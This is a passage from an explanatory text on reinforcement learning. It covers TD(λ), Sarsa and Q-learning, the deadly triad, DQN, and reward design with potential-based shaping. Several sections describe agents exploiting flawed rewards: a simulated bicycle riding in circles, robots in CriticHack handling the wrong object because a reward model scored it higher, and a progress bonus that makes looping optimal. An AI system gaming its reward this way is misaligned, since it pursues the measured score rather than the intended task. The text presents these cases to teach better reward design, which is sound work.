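Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ:ₜ₊₁ + λGₜ:ₜ₊₂ + λ²Gₜ:ₜ₊₃ + …)

If λ is 0.8, the one-step return has weight 0.2, the two-step return 0.16 and the three-step return 0.128. Once the episode has ended, all the remaining weight goes to the actual return. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and setting it to 1 gives a Monte Carlo method.

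To apply this formula directly, the agent must wait for future rewards. TD(λ) gets nearly the same result without waiting, by updating the estimates for earlier states at each step. It gives each state an *eligibility trace*, a number that records how recently and how often the agent has visited that state. On every step, the agent multiplies all the traces by γλ and then adds 1 to the current state's trace. The agent computes the one-step TD error, δₜ, and changes each state's estimate by α × δₜ × that state's trace. Each error therefore corrects the estimates for the states that led up to it, with most of the correction going to the most recent ones.

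Suppose that the first episode of the five-state random walk goes straight from C to D to E and off the right end. All the estimates start at 0.5, and α is 0.1. The only nonzero TD error comes at the end, and it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With λ = 0.8, the traces at that moment are 1 for E, 0.8 for D and 0.64 for C. The methods produce these estimates:

| Method | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
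| Two-step TD | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.8 | 0.532 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The backward method matches the λ-return method exactly if the agent waits until the episode ends to apply its updates. TD(λ) normally applies them at every time step, which gives a close match when the step size is small. When the step size is large, TD(λ) can do much worse than the λ-return method and may become unstable.

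No theory gives the best λ in advance. Sutton and Barto plot results from four test problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. An intermediate value generally worked best in each, and performance often fell sharply as λ approached 1. They recommend traces when rewards arrive after long delays or when the state is not fully Markov, since longer returns depend less on the value estimates of intermediate states. Traces also need extra computation at every step. When a fast simulator can supply unlimited data, it is often better to use that computation for more one-step updates.

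### When the estimates converge

For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, TD(0) converges to v_π with probability 1 under two main conditions. First, the agent must keep returning to every state, because it updates a state's estimate only after visiting that state. Second, the step sizes for each state must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the estimate can move as far as necessary from a bad initial value. The sum of their squares must also be finite, so that the effect of random outcomes dies away. A step size of 1/k on the kth visit to a state meets both requirements. A step size of 1/k² shrinks too quickly, because the sum is only about 1.64 and the estimate may stop short of the correct value.

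The proof relies on the contraction argument for repeated policy evaluation. For any state, the average TD target equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with the current estimates. TD(0) is therefore a noisy version of policy evaluation that moves an estimate only part of the way to its target on each update. The shrinking step sizes average out the noise. Similar guarantees hold for n-step methods and TD(λ), and for undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends.

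In practice, people often use a constant step size, which violates the condition on the squares. If the constant is small enough, the estimates converge only *in the mean*, meaning that their average over many independent runs approaches v_π while those in any one run keep fluctuating. This can be useful if the environment changes slowly, because the agent keeps adjusting its estimates.

These results establish which values the estimates converge to, but not how quickly. TD usually converges faster than constant-step Monte Carlo on tasks with random outcomes, but Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that nobody had proved that either method is faster, and that it was not clear how to state the question formally. The guarantees also assume that the values are stored in a table and that the policy is fixed. They may not hold when a neural network replaces the table, or when the method learns about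 one policy while following another.

### From Samuel to Sutton

Samuel's checkers program learned from its own later scores, but unlike the modern update, it received no reward for winning and gave finished games no special value. His method could in principle have settled on the useless solution of scoring every position the same, which leaves no differences to correct. Samuel knew this and tried to prevent it by fixing a large weight on the number of pieces each side had. The program still sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and Samuel had to set its largest adjustable weight to zero. In TD(0), the rewards and the fixed value of 0 at the end of an episode tie the estimates to real outcomes.

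Another source of TD learning was research on animals, which had shown that a signal that regularly precedes food can itself become rewarding. In 1954 Marvin Minsky suggested that this might matter for learning machines. Sutton took up the connection in 1978, when he developed Klopf's ideas into learning rules driven by changes between successive predictions. He and Barto then built a model of animal conditioning based on the same principle. In 1981 they came across a 1977 paper by Ian Witten that contained the rule now called TD(0), as part of a method for controlling a system. The paper appears to be the first publication of a TD learning rule.

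Sutton's 1988 paper separated the method from control and presented it as a general way of learning to predict. It introduced the name "temporal-difference learning", TD(λ) and the random walk example, and proved that TD(0) converges in the mean. Peter Dayan proved convergence with probability 1 in 1992, and other researchers extended the result in 1994.

Also in 1992, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, combined TD(λ) with a neural network that estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The only reward came from winning, so the TD error on most moves was the change in that estimate. The first version started with random weights and almost no knowledge of backgammon. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as the best earlier programs, which relied on extensive expert knowledge. Later versions, which added expert features and a search a few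 moves ahead, came close to or possibly surpassed the best human players.

### Dopamine and the TD error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that neurons in the midbrain of monkeys fire in a pattern much like a TD error. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation across much of the brain. They fired in a burst when the animal received an unexpected reward. After a cue had come to predict the reward, the burst occurred at the cue, and the reward caused no change. If the reward didn't arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate. The TD error follows the same pattern. Suppose the reward is 1, there is no discounting, and the cue has reached its correct value of 1. The unexpected cue then produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the reward produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a missing reward produces 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026),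 in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons showed this pattern, and that later experiments found similar signals in other species. Experiments on rats provide causal evidence too. Animals normally learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the reward, but rats did learn about it when experimenters activated their dopamine neurons.

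Other findings are harder to explain. Dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a simple TD model predicts no error there. TD models can reproduce these ramps with extra assumptions about how value grows near the goal. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that the ramps depend on the time between trials, which no established TD principle predicts. The paper favours a rival model called ANCCR, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it. An experiment by Qian and colleagues seemed to count against ANCCR because extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they came without a cue than when a different cue preceded them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would have protected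 the original association. In support of TD learning, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) proposes a brain circuit that could compute the TD error directly.

Dopamine may not carry a single signal. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) found that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, fits a prediction error that uses only part of the available information. Other experiments link dopamine to learning that involves no reward, which Dudhabhate and Costa regard as the most serious challenge to the TD account. They expect researchers either to improve the theory significantly or to abandon it, but do not predict which. Costa's own experiments support a compromise in which dopamine signals prediction errors about more than reward.

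## How do learned values turn into behaviour, and when does the learning fail?

TD(0) estimates how much reward a fixed policy will bring. To improve on that policy, an agent must also use its estimates to choose actions. An agent without a model of its environment cannot choose actions from state values alone, so it learns a table Q of action values and compares the entries for its current state.

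### Exploration

An agent that always picks the action with the largest entry can keep choosing a worse action. Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with every entry at 0 and waits the first time its battery is low. Waiting earns 1, so that entry rises, while the entries for searching and recharging stay at 0. Because waiting leaves the battery low, a greedy robot will then wait forever and never learn that recharging is worth more.

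The simplest remedy is an *ε-greedy* policy, which usually takes the greedy action but with a small probability ε picks at random from all available actions. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes a non-greedy action on 7.5% of steps, because a quarter of the random picks are the greedy action. Exploration continues to hurt performance even after the agent has learned a good policy. In one of Sutton and Barto's grid tasks, the greedy policy eventually reached the goal in the minimum of 15 steps, but continued exploration with ε = 0.1 kept the average at about 17.

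### Sarsa and Q-learning

Two standard methods learn action values with TD updates. *Sarsa* uses

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α (Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ))

and *Q-learning* uses

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α (Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ))

Sarsa and Q-learning differ only in the estimate they use for the next state. Sarsa uses the entry for the action that the agent takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning uses the largest entry, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa's name comes from the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action.

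Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. In the next state, the best action has an estimated value of −10, but the agent explores and takes an action with an estimated value of −110. Sarsa's target is −1 − 110 = −111, while Q-learning's is −1 − 10 = −11.

Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns the values of the policy the agent follows, including its random actions. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns about the greedy policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one. With a table, Q-learning converges to q∗ with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink as TD(0) requires. Sarsa reaches an optimal policy only if exploration also falls to zero, for example with ε = 1/t at step t.

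### The cliff

Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and both methods explore with ε = 0.1.

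Q-learning learned the shortest route, which takes 13 moves and runs right along the edge. Sarsa learned a longer and safer route through the upper part of the grid. During training, Q-learning collected less reward than Sarsa because its random actions sometimes took the agent over the edge.

On the edge route, ten cells lie directly above the cliff, and in each one the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping down at random. About 22% of crossings therefore end in a fall, an average loss of about 29 points per completed trip. A detour through the top row adds only four moves. Q-learning learns a very low value for stepping down, but it computes its target as if the agent will take the best action from the next cell, so the risk of a random step never lowers the value of walking along the edge.

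Neither method is wrong. If the agent stops exploring after training, the edge route is best and Sarsa's detour wastes moves. If ε gradually falls to zero during training, both methods end up with the edge route. Q-learning, like Sarsa, would account for falls caused by a slippery floor, because the slipping would be part of the environment rather than the agent's exploration.

The same penalty can therefore produce different behaviour under different learning rules. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 after seeing Q-learning's agent fall would not change the route, because the greedy policy never falls and so never incurs the penalty. A later section covers how large a penalty must be.

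*Expected Sarsa* replaces the entry for the next action with the average of the entries for all possible next actions, weighted by each action's probability under the policy. It still takes exploration into account but removes the noise from sampling a single action. On the cliff task it kept Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning and worked well with a wider range of step sizes.

### Overestimation

The maximum in Q-learning's target also makes estimates too high. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, because the maximum tends to select the action with the largest positive error.

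In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, to a state with many actions. Each of those actions ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1, so going left is always a mistake. But some of the noisy estimates of these rewards are positive, so Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right. Even after long training, it goes left about 5% more often than it should.

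*Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update at each step. To update Q₁, it finds the action with the largest entry in Q₁ for the next state and uses that action's entry in Q₂ in the target. An action overestimated by chance in one table is unlikely to be overestimated in the other. In the example, this nearly eliminates the problem. The method needs twice as much memory as Q-learning but no more computation per step.

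### Policy gradients

An agent can also learn a policy directly, without choosing actions by their values. This helps when the best policy is random. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor of three cells that look identical to the agent. It can go left or right, but in the middle cell each action moves it the opposite way, and every step gives a reward of −1. An ε-greedy agent has to favour the same direction in every cell. With ε = 0.1, its expected return is about −44 if it favours right and −82 if it favours left. The best policy goes right with a probability of 0.59 and has an expected return of −11.6.

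*Policy gradient* methods store the policy in a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A common choice gives each action a preference h(s, a) and makes its probability proportional to e raised to the power h(s, a). The basic method, *REINFORCE*, updates the parameters after an episode:

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ, θ)

The last part, from ∇ onwards, is a *gradient*, which gives the direction of change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took. A large return produces a large step in that direction. The *policy gradient theorem* implies that these updates increase the expected return on average if the step size is small enough, even if the agent does not know how a new policy would change the states it visits.

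REINFORCE can be slow because returns vary a great deal. Suppose there is one state with two equally likely actions, which earn 101 and 99. The gradient for the first action's preference is 0.5 when the agent takes that action and −0.5 when it takes the other. Ignoring the step size, the preference changes by +50.5 or −49.5, for an average of +0.5. If we subtract 100 from both returns, the preference changes by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the first action and −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 for the second. The average is the same, but the update no longer varies. Subtracting a *baseline* like this does not change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

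A natural baseline is the value of the state. What remains is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

A_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − v_π(s)

Under the robot's best policy, the advantage on a low battery is 0 for recharging, about −0.5 for waiting and about −0.9 for searching.

### Actor-critic methods and generalised advantage estimation

The agent does not know its advantages, but it can estimate them with TD errors. If V is correct, the average TD error after taking action a in state s is exactly A_π(s, a). An *actor-critic* method learns two things at once. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function that learns by TD. In the simplest version, the critic uses the TD error δₜ to correct its estimate for Sₜ, and the actor uses the same number in place of the return:

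θ ← θ + α δₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ, θ)

If a step goes better than the critic predicted, the action becomes more likely. As in TD(0), the agent can learn at every step, but an inaccurate critic can bias the updates and push the policy in the wrong direction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this bias is worse than noise, because more data averages out noise but may not remove bias.

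Their estimator combines TD errors from later steps in the same way as TD(λ):

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here too, λ trades bias against variance. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step TD error, and setting it to 1 gives Gₜ − V(Sₜ), the actual return minus the critic's prediction. On the drive home, the TD errors were +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0 minutes, where a positive number means slower than expected. The estimate for the first leg is 10 when λ is 0, about 9.1 when λ is 0.5 and 13 when λ is 1.

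Schulman and colleagues trained simulated two-legged robots to run with this method, using the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience. The best λ was much lower than the best γ. They suggest this is because λ adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic if the aim is to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. Some methods for training language models do without a critic, as a later section explains.

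### The deadly triad

Large problems need *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a formula or neural network whose parameters w determine the estimates for all states. The TD update becomes

w ← w + α δₜ ∇v̂(Sₜ, w)

where v̂(s, w) is the estimate for state s. Changing the parameters to correct one state's estimate also changes the estimates for other states. This lets the agent generalise to states it has never visited, but it can also make the estimates grow without limit.

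The smallest example has two states and a single parameter w. The first state's estimate is w, and the second's is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are 0, so the correct values are 0 and w = 0 represents them exactly. Suppose that w starts at 10, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and that the agent learns only from the step between the two states:

| Update | First state's estimate, w | Second state's estimate, 2w | Target, 0.9 × 2w | TD error |
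|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 10.80 | 21.60 | 19.44 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 11.66 | 23.33 | 21.00 | 9.33 |
| 11 | 21.59 | 43.18 | 38.86 | 17.27 |

Each update moves the first estimate towards the target, but it moves the target even further in the same direction. The update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is 1.08 here, so after 100 updates w is about 22,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and w diverges whenever γ is above 0.5.

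Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning together cause this, and Sutton and Barto call the combination the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of them prevents the problem in this example. With a table, the second state's entry would stay at 20, and the first state's would settle at 18. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, 0, and w would shrink to 0.

With on-policy learning, the agent would also learn from what happens after the second state. Suppose the episode then ends with a reward of 0. The second state's TD error is −2w and its gradient is 2, so this update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. Together, the two updates multiply w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w goes to 0 over repeated episodes. An off-policy learner misses this correction if the agent leaves the second state by an action that the policy it is learning about would never take.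 The learner discards that step because it provides no evidence about the policy.

The example is only a fragment of an MDP, but Leemon Baird built a complete one with seven states in which the estimates also diverge. All its rewards are 0, and the parameters can represent the correct values exactly, so the failure isn't caused by too small a model. Noisy data isn't the cause either, because the estimates diverge for any positive step size even if the program removes all randomness by averaging over every possible next state.

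Murphy (2024) argues in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that such divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods usually do not minimise any fixed objective. The contraction argument for value iteration also fails, since the largest error in the two-state example grows by 8% with every update instead of shrinking. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used a linear approximation to analyse when an update to a neural network is still a contraction, and used this analysis to design a stable algorithm.

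Each part of the triad is hard to give up because large problems need function approximation, bootstrapping usually makes learning much faster, and off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old data or learn about many policies from one stream of experience. A method that uses only two of the three can avoid divergence but is not guaranteed to, since on-policy TD with a nonlinear model diverges in some contrived cases.

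### TD-Gammon and the Atari network

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, used function approximation and bootstrapping but learned on-policy, from games it played against itself. Its network received 198 numbers describing a position. After each roll of the dice, the program scored the position that each of its 20 or so possible moves would produce and chose the move with the best score. Version 1.0 lost to leading human players by 13 points over 51 games, while version 3.0 beat one by 6 points over 20 games. Experts adopted some of its opening moves.

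DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2013 and 2015, had all three parts of the triad. It learned to play 49 Atari video games from screen images, using Q-learning and the same settings for every game. For each game, a fresh network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. DQN beat the best earlier learning systems on all but six games, and it beat a professional human tester on 22. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires long-term planning, it did about as well as random play.

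DQN had three features to make learning more stable. It used *experience replay*, storing past steps and training on random samples of them so that successive updates were not all about similar situations. It calculated the estimates in the targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that was updated only occasionally. It also limited each TD error to between −1 and 1. In tests on five games, replay and the target network each improved scores significantly, and using both improved them much more.

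None of these features removes the triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN uses all three parts, and replay makes the learning more off-policy because the stored steps come from older policies. A target network does not stop w from diverging in the two-state example. If the copy holds w at 10, the main network's w rises to 18 and stops. When the program refreshes the copy, w rises to 32.4, and it keeps growing with each later refresh. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studies theoretically how target networks can help in linear methods.

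DQN also simplified the reward to +1 for any rise in the score and −1 for any fall. This let one step size work for every game, but the agent was then maximising the discounted number of rises minus falls, not the score. Passing up a large bonus for several small ones was therefore consistent with the reward it was given.

### Training large value networks

Larger value networks often perform worse than smaller ones, although larger networks usually perform better in supervised learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the worse performance to overfitting, unstable optimisation and *plasticity loss*. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep fitting new targets, which matters in TD learning because the targets change as the estimates do.

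Enlarging a critic, the network that estimates values, can make it perform much worse. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a steady range, was the most important design choice for critics with about 3 million parameters. At 33 million and 139 million parameters, ordinary densely connected critics did much worse on simulated running tasks, and some collapsed completely. Neither a better architecture nor a better training procedure was enough on its own. For transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, *TQL* (2026) traces the problem to a collapse of attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input, and reports that preventing the collapse lets larger critics perform better.

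In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied which warning signs matter. They did 612 training runs on simulated robots, mostly with an off-policy actor-critic method called SAC, and deliberately used wide critics without normalisation. A monitor stopped any run in which the critic's loss or value estimates exploded. In a walking task with four updates per step of experience, it stopped 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds.

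Inactive units in the network, a common sign of plasticity loss, did not predict which runs would fail. On another task, critics with more than three quarters of their units inactive kept learning. Fast early growth in the size of the value estimates was a better predictor, even when the estimates were still less than a hundredth of the level at which runs failed. It was only moderately accurate on the walking task but very accurate on another. With a different algorithm, TD3, it did no better than chance.

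Layer normalisation prevented the explosions in the walking task, where the monitor stopped 17 of 32 ordinary runs but none of the 32 normalised ones. However, in the pairs where neither run failed, the return with the normalised critic was about a third of the return with the ordinary one, so stable values don't guarantee good behaviour. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats diverging values as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss.

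Value estimates can also be badly wrong without growing without limit. One-step TD passes information back one step at a time, and each step can add an error. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that these errors accumulated in long tasks, and that larger networks or lower learning rates helped little or not at all. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) adds a check based on the fact that acting optimally from a state must be worth at least as much, on average, as following the recorded actions for n steps and then acting optimally. The method penalises estimates that violate such inequalities, and it performed better than both one-step and n-step TD on simulated movement and object-handling tasks. Because the inequality holds only on average, a lucky outcome in a random environment can introduce some bias.

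### A bad reward or a failure of learning?

When a trained agent behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to maximise a good one. The behaviour alone may not show which. In the walking task, a designer who ran only one seed and saw it fail might have rewritten the reward, although about half the runs with that reward did not diverge.

People often judge a reward learned from human data by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this method cannot show whether the reward misrepresents what people want or the policy has failed to maximise the reward. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it is also unclear how much the results depend on the choice of algorithm, network and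 amount of computation.

A more direct test is to compare the average return of the behaviour the agent learned with that of the behaviour the designer wanted, using the same reward and discount factor. If the wanted behaviour has the higher return, the learning is at fault. If the learned behaviour has the higher return, better learning will not help, and the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor. On the cliff, the edge route earns −13 without exploration and the top-row detour earns −17, so a designer who wants the agent to take the detour even when it isn't exploring needs a different reward.

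The value estimates can also provide evidence of failure. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can be larger than 100, so an estimate of 10,000 must be wrong. Comparing the critic's predictions with the returns the agent later receives reveals less obvious errors. A small TD error shows only that the estimates agree with one another, so *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* separately measured their error against the true optimal values. Repeating the training with several seeds also helps, as does solving a small version of the task exactly by dynamic programming. If the exact solution also produces bad behaviour, the learning algorithm is not the cause.

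Someone who already has a trusted reward can compare a new one against it without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC, a distance for such comparisons that ignores differences between rewards that can never affect the best policy. However, people usually learn a reward because they cannot write down the correct one, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes. That paper instead examines which parts of the input affect the learned reward and how the reward responds to altered inputs.

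Comparing the rewards for two behaviours does not show whether a third would earn more than both. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots trained with rewards from a model that judged images of their work. The model scored successes higher than failures overall, and the robots succeeded more often as training went on, but they also handled the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low. Handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher, so training made it more common. The paper recommends scoring the initial policy's failures before training, because a failure with an unusually high score can reveal the fault in the reward.

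## How should a reward be designed so that the agent learns the intended task?

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including taking pieces and controlling the centre of the board. If the designer adds 0.2 for each piece the program takes, it can earn more by losing than by winning. A loss with twelve captures brings 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, while a win with one capture brings 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

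Knowledge about how to play is still useful, but Sutton and Barto would put it in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. If the designer is wrong about the importance of the centre, the agent can then correct the mistake through experience, which it could not do if the mistake were in the reward, because the reward defines the task.

Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how, but the line between the two depends on what the designer cares about. For a robot arm that picks up objects, they suggest a reward of 1 for each object it places correctly and a small penalty for jerky movement. The penalty makes sense if smooth movement is part of the goal. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the textbook also breaks its own rule by giving one agent a bonus for trying actions it has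 not tried for a long time, to encourage exploration.

### Sparse rewards

A reward for winning or for reaching a goal is usually *sparse*, meaning that the reward is 0 on almost every step. The agent may wander for a long time without succeeding. If all its value estimates start at 0, every TD error is 0 until the first success, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. When a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four possible actions each time, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

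Rewarding an agent only for reaching the goal can fail abruptly as a task grows. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents this way on a task that required them to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents trained on a 5 × 5 grid succeeded in 99.8% of episodes, while those trained for the same number of episodes on an 8 × 8 grid succeeded in 2.3%.

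A sparse reward can also leave out part of the goal. Suppose a robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 on every other step, without discounting. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, whether it takes 10 steps or 10,000, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. Sutton and Barto's maze robot instead receives −1 on every step until it escapes, so a 10-step escape earns −10 and a 100-step escape earns −100. Discounting the original reward also favors speed. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 and one on the twentieth about 0.14.

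The reward of −1 per step also encourages exploration if the value estimates start at 0. Each action the robot tries gets a negative estimate, so even a greedy robot will prefer actions it hasn't tried.

### Scaling rewards and adding a constant

A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number without changing which policy is best, because this multiplies every return by that number and keeps the policies' ranking the same. It can still affect learning, since larger rewards produce larger updates, which may be too large for the chosen step size.

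Adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task with discounting, because every return rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. For the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of a high battery from 16.95 to 26.95 and that of a low battery from 15.25 to 25.25.

In an episodic task, a longer episode collects the constant more often. The maze robot shows how much this can matter:

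| Added to every reward | Reward per step | 10-step escape | 100-step escape | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −10 | −100 | escape quickly |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 | never escape |

Subtracting a constant from every reward can make the agent end an episode early. If a robot earns 1 per step for collecting cans and can end the episode at any time by going home, subtracting 2 from every reward makes it best to go home at once. A constant is harmless in episodic tasks only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts.

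### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a much larger family of safe changes. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be a guess at how close the state is to the goal. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path the agent might take:

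(γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)) + γ(γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)) + γ²(γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)) + …

The term γΦ(S₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(S₂), and so on. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(Sₙ) − Φ(S₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, and the total is −Φ(S₀). The agent's actions have no effect on this total. For every policy π, the new action values are therefore

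q′_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove this for tasks without an end and note that shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours, good and bad, that share the same starting conditions. It may not preserve the ranking of two behaviours that start in different states, because it then subtracts different potentials from their values.

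As an example, take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, followed by a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The designer sets the potentials of A, B and C to 0, 1 and 2, and that of the goal to 0. The next table compares potential-based shaping with a simpler scheme that pays 1 for every step towards the goal:

| Step | Potential-based shaping | Simple progress bonus |
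|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 1 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| C to B | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0 |

Without any extra reward, walking straight from A to the goal has a return of 0.81. Potential-based shaping leaves this return unchanged because A has a potential of 0: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (1 − 2) = 0.81. With the same shaping, a round trip between A and B earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. With the progress bonus, the direct walk earns 3.52, but walking back and forth forever earns 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

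In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used a version of Sarsa with eligibility traces to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to the account quoted in Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It gained a net reward from each circle because it was rewarded on the half that led towards the goal and not penalised on the way back. With a distance-based potential and no discounting, the penalty for riding away would have exactly cancelled the reward for riding closer.

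### The terminal state and other conditions

If an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(Sₙ) stays in the sum, so the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. Suppose cell B also borders a pit that ends the episode with no reward, and the designer gives the pit a potential of 2 because it is as close to the goal as C. An agent in B earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 by jumping into the pit, but 0.8 + 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −0.1 by walking to the goal. If the pit's potential is 0, jumping earns −1 and walking to the goal is best again. A time limit can cause a similar problem if it ends episodes in states with different potentials.

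This condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward is safe only in some tasks. Giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ) adds exactly c to each reward. But in an episodic task the terminal state must have a potential of 0, so the amount added to the last reward would have to differ from c.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng and colleagues, also proves a converse. When a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, any addition without this form could make a bad policy optimal. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom and can, for instance, safely lower the reward for an action that the best policy never takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

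The most helpful potential is v∗. With it, the expected reward for each action, including shaping, equals that action's advantage under the optimal policy, so an agent that considered only its next reward would act optimally. A designer who knew v∗ would not need to train the agent, but a rough guess at v∗ can provide some of the benefit. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals the agent has reached.

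### Shaping as a starting guess

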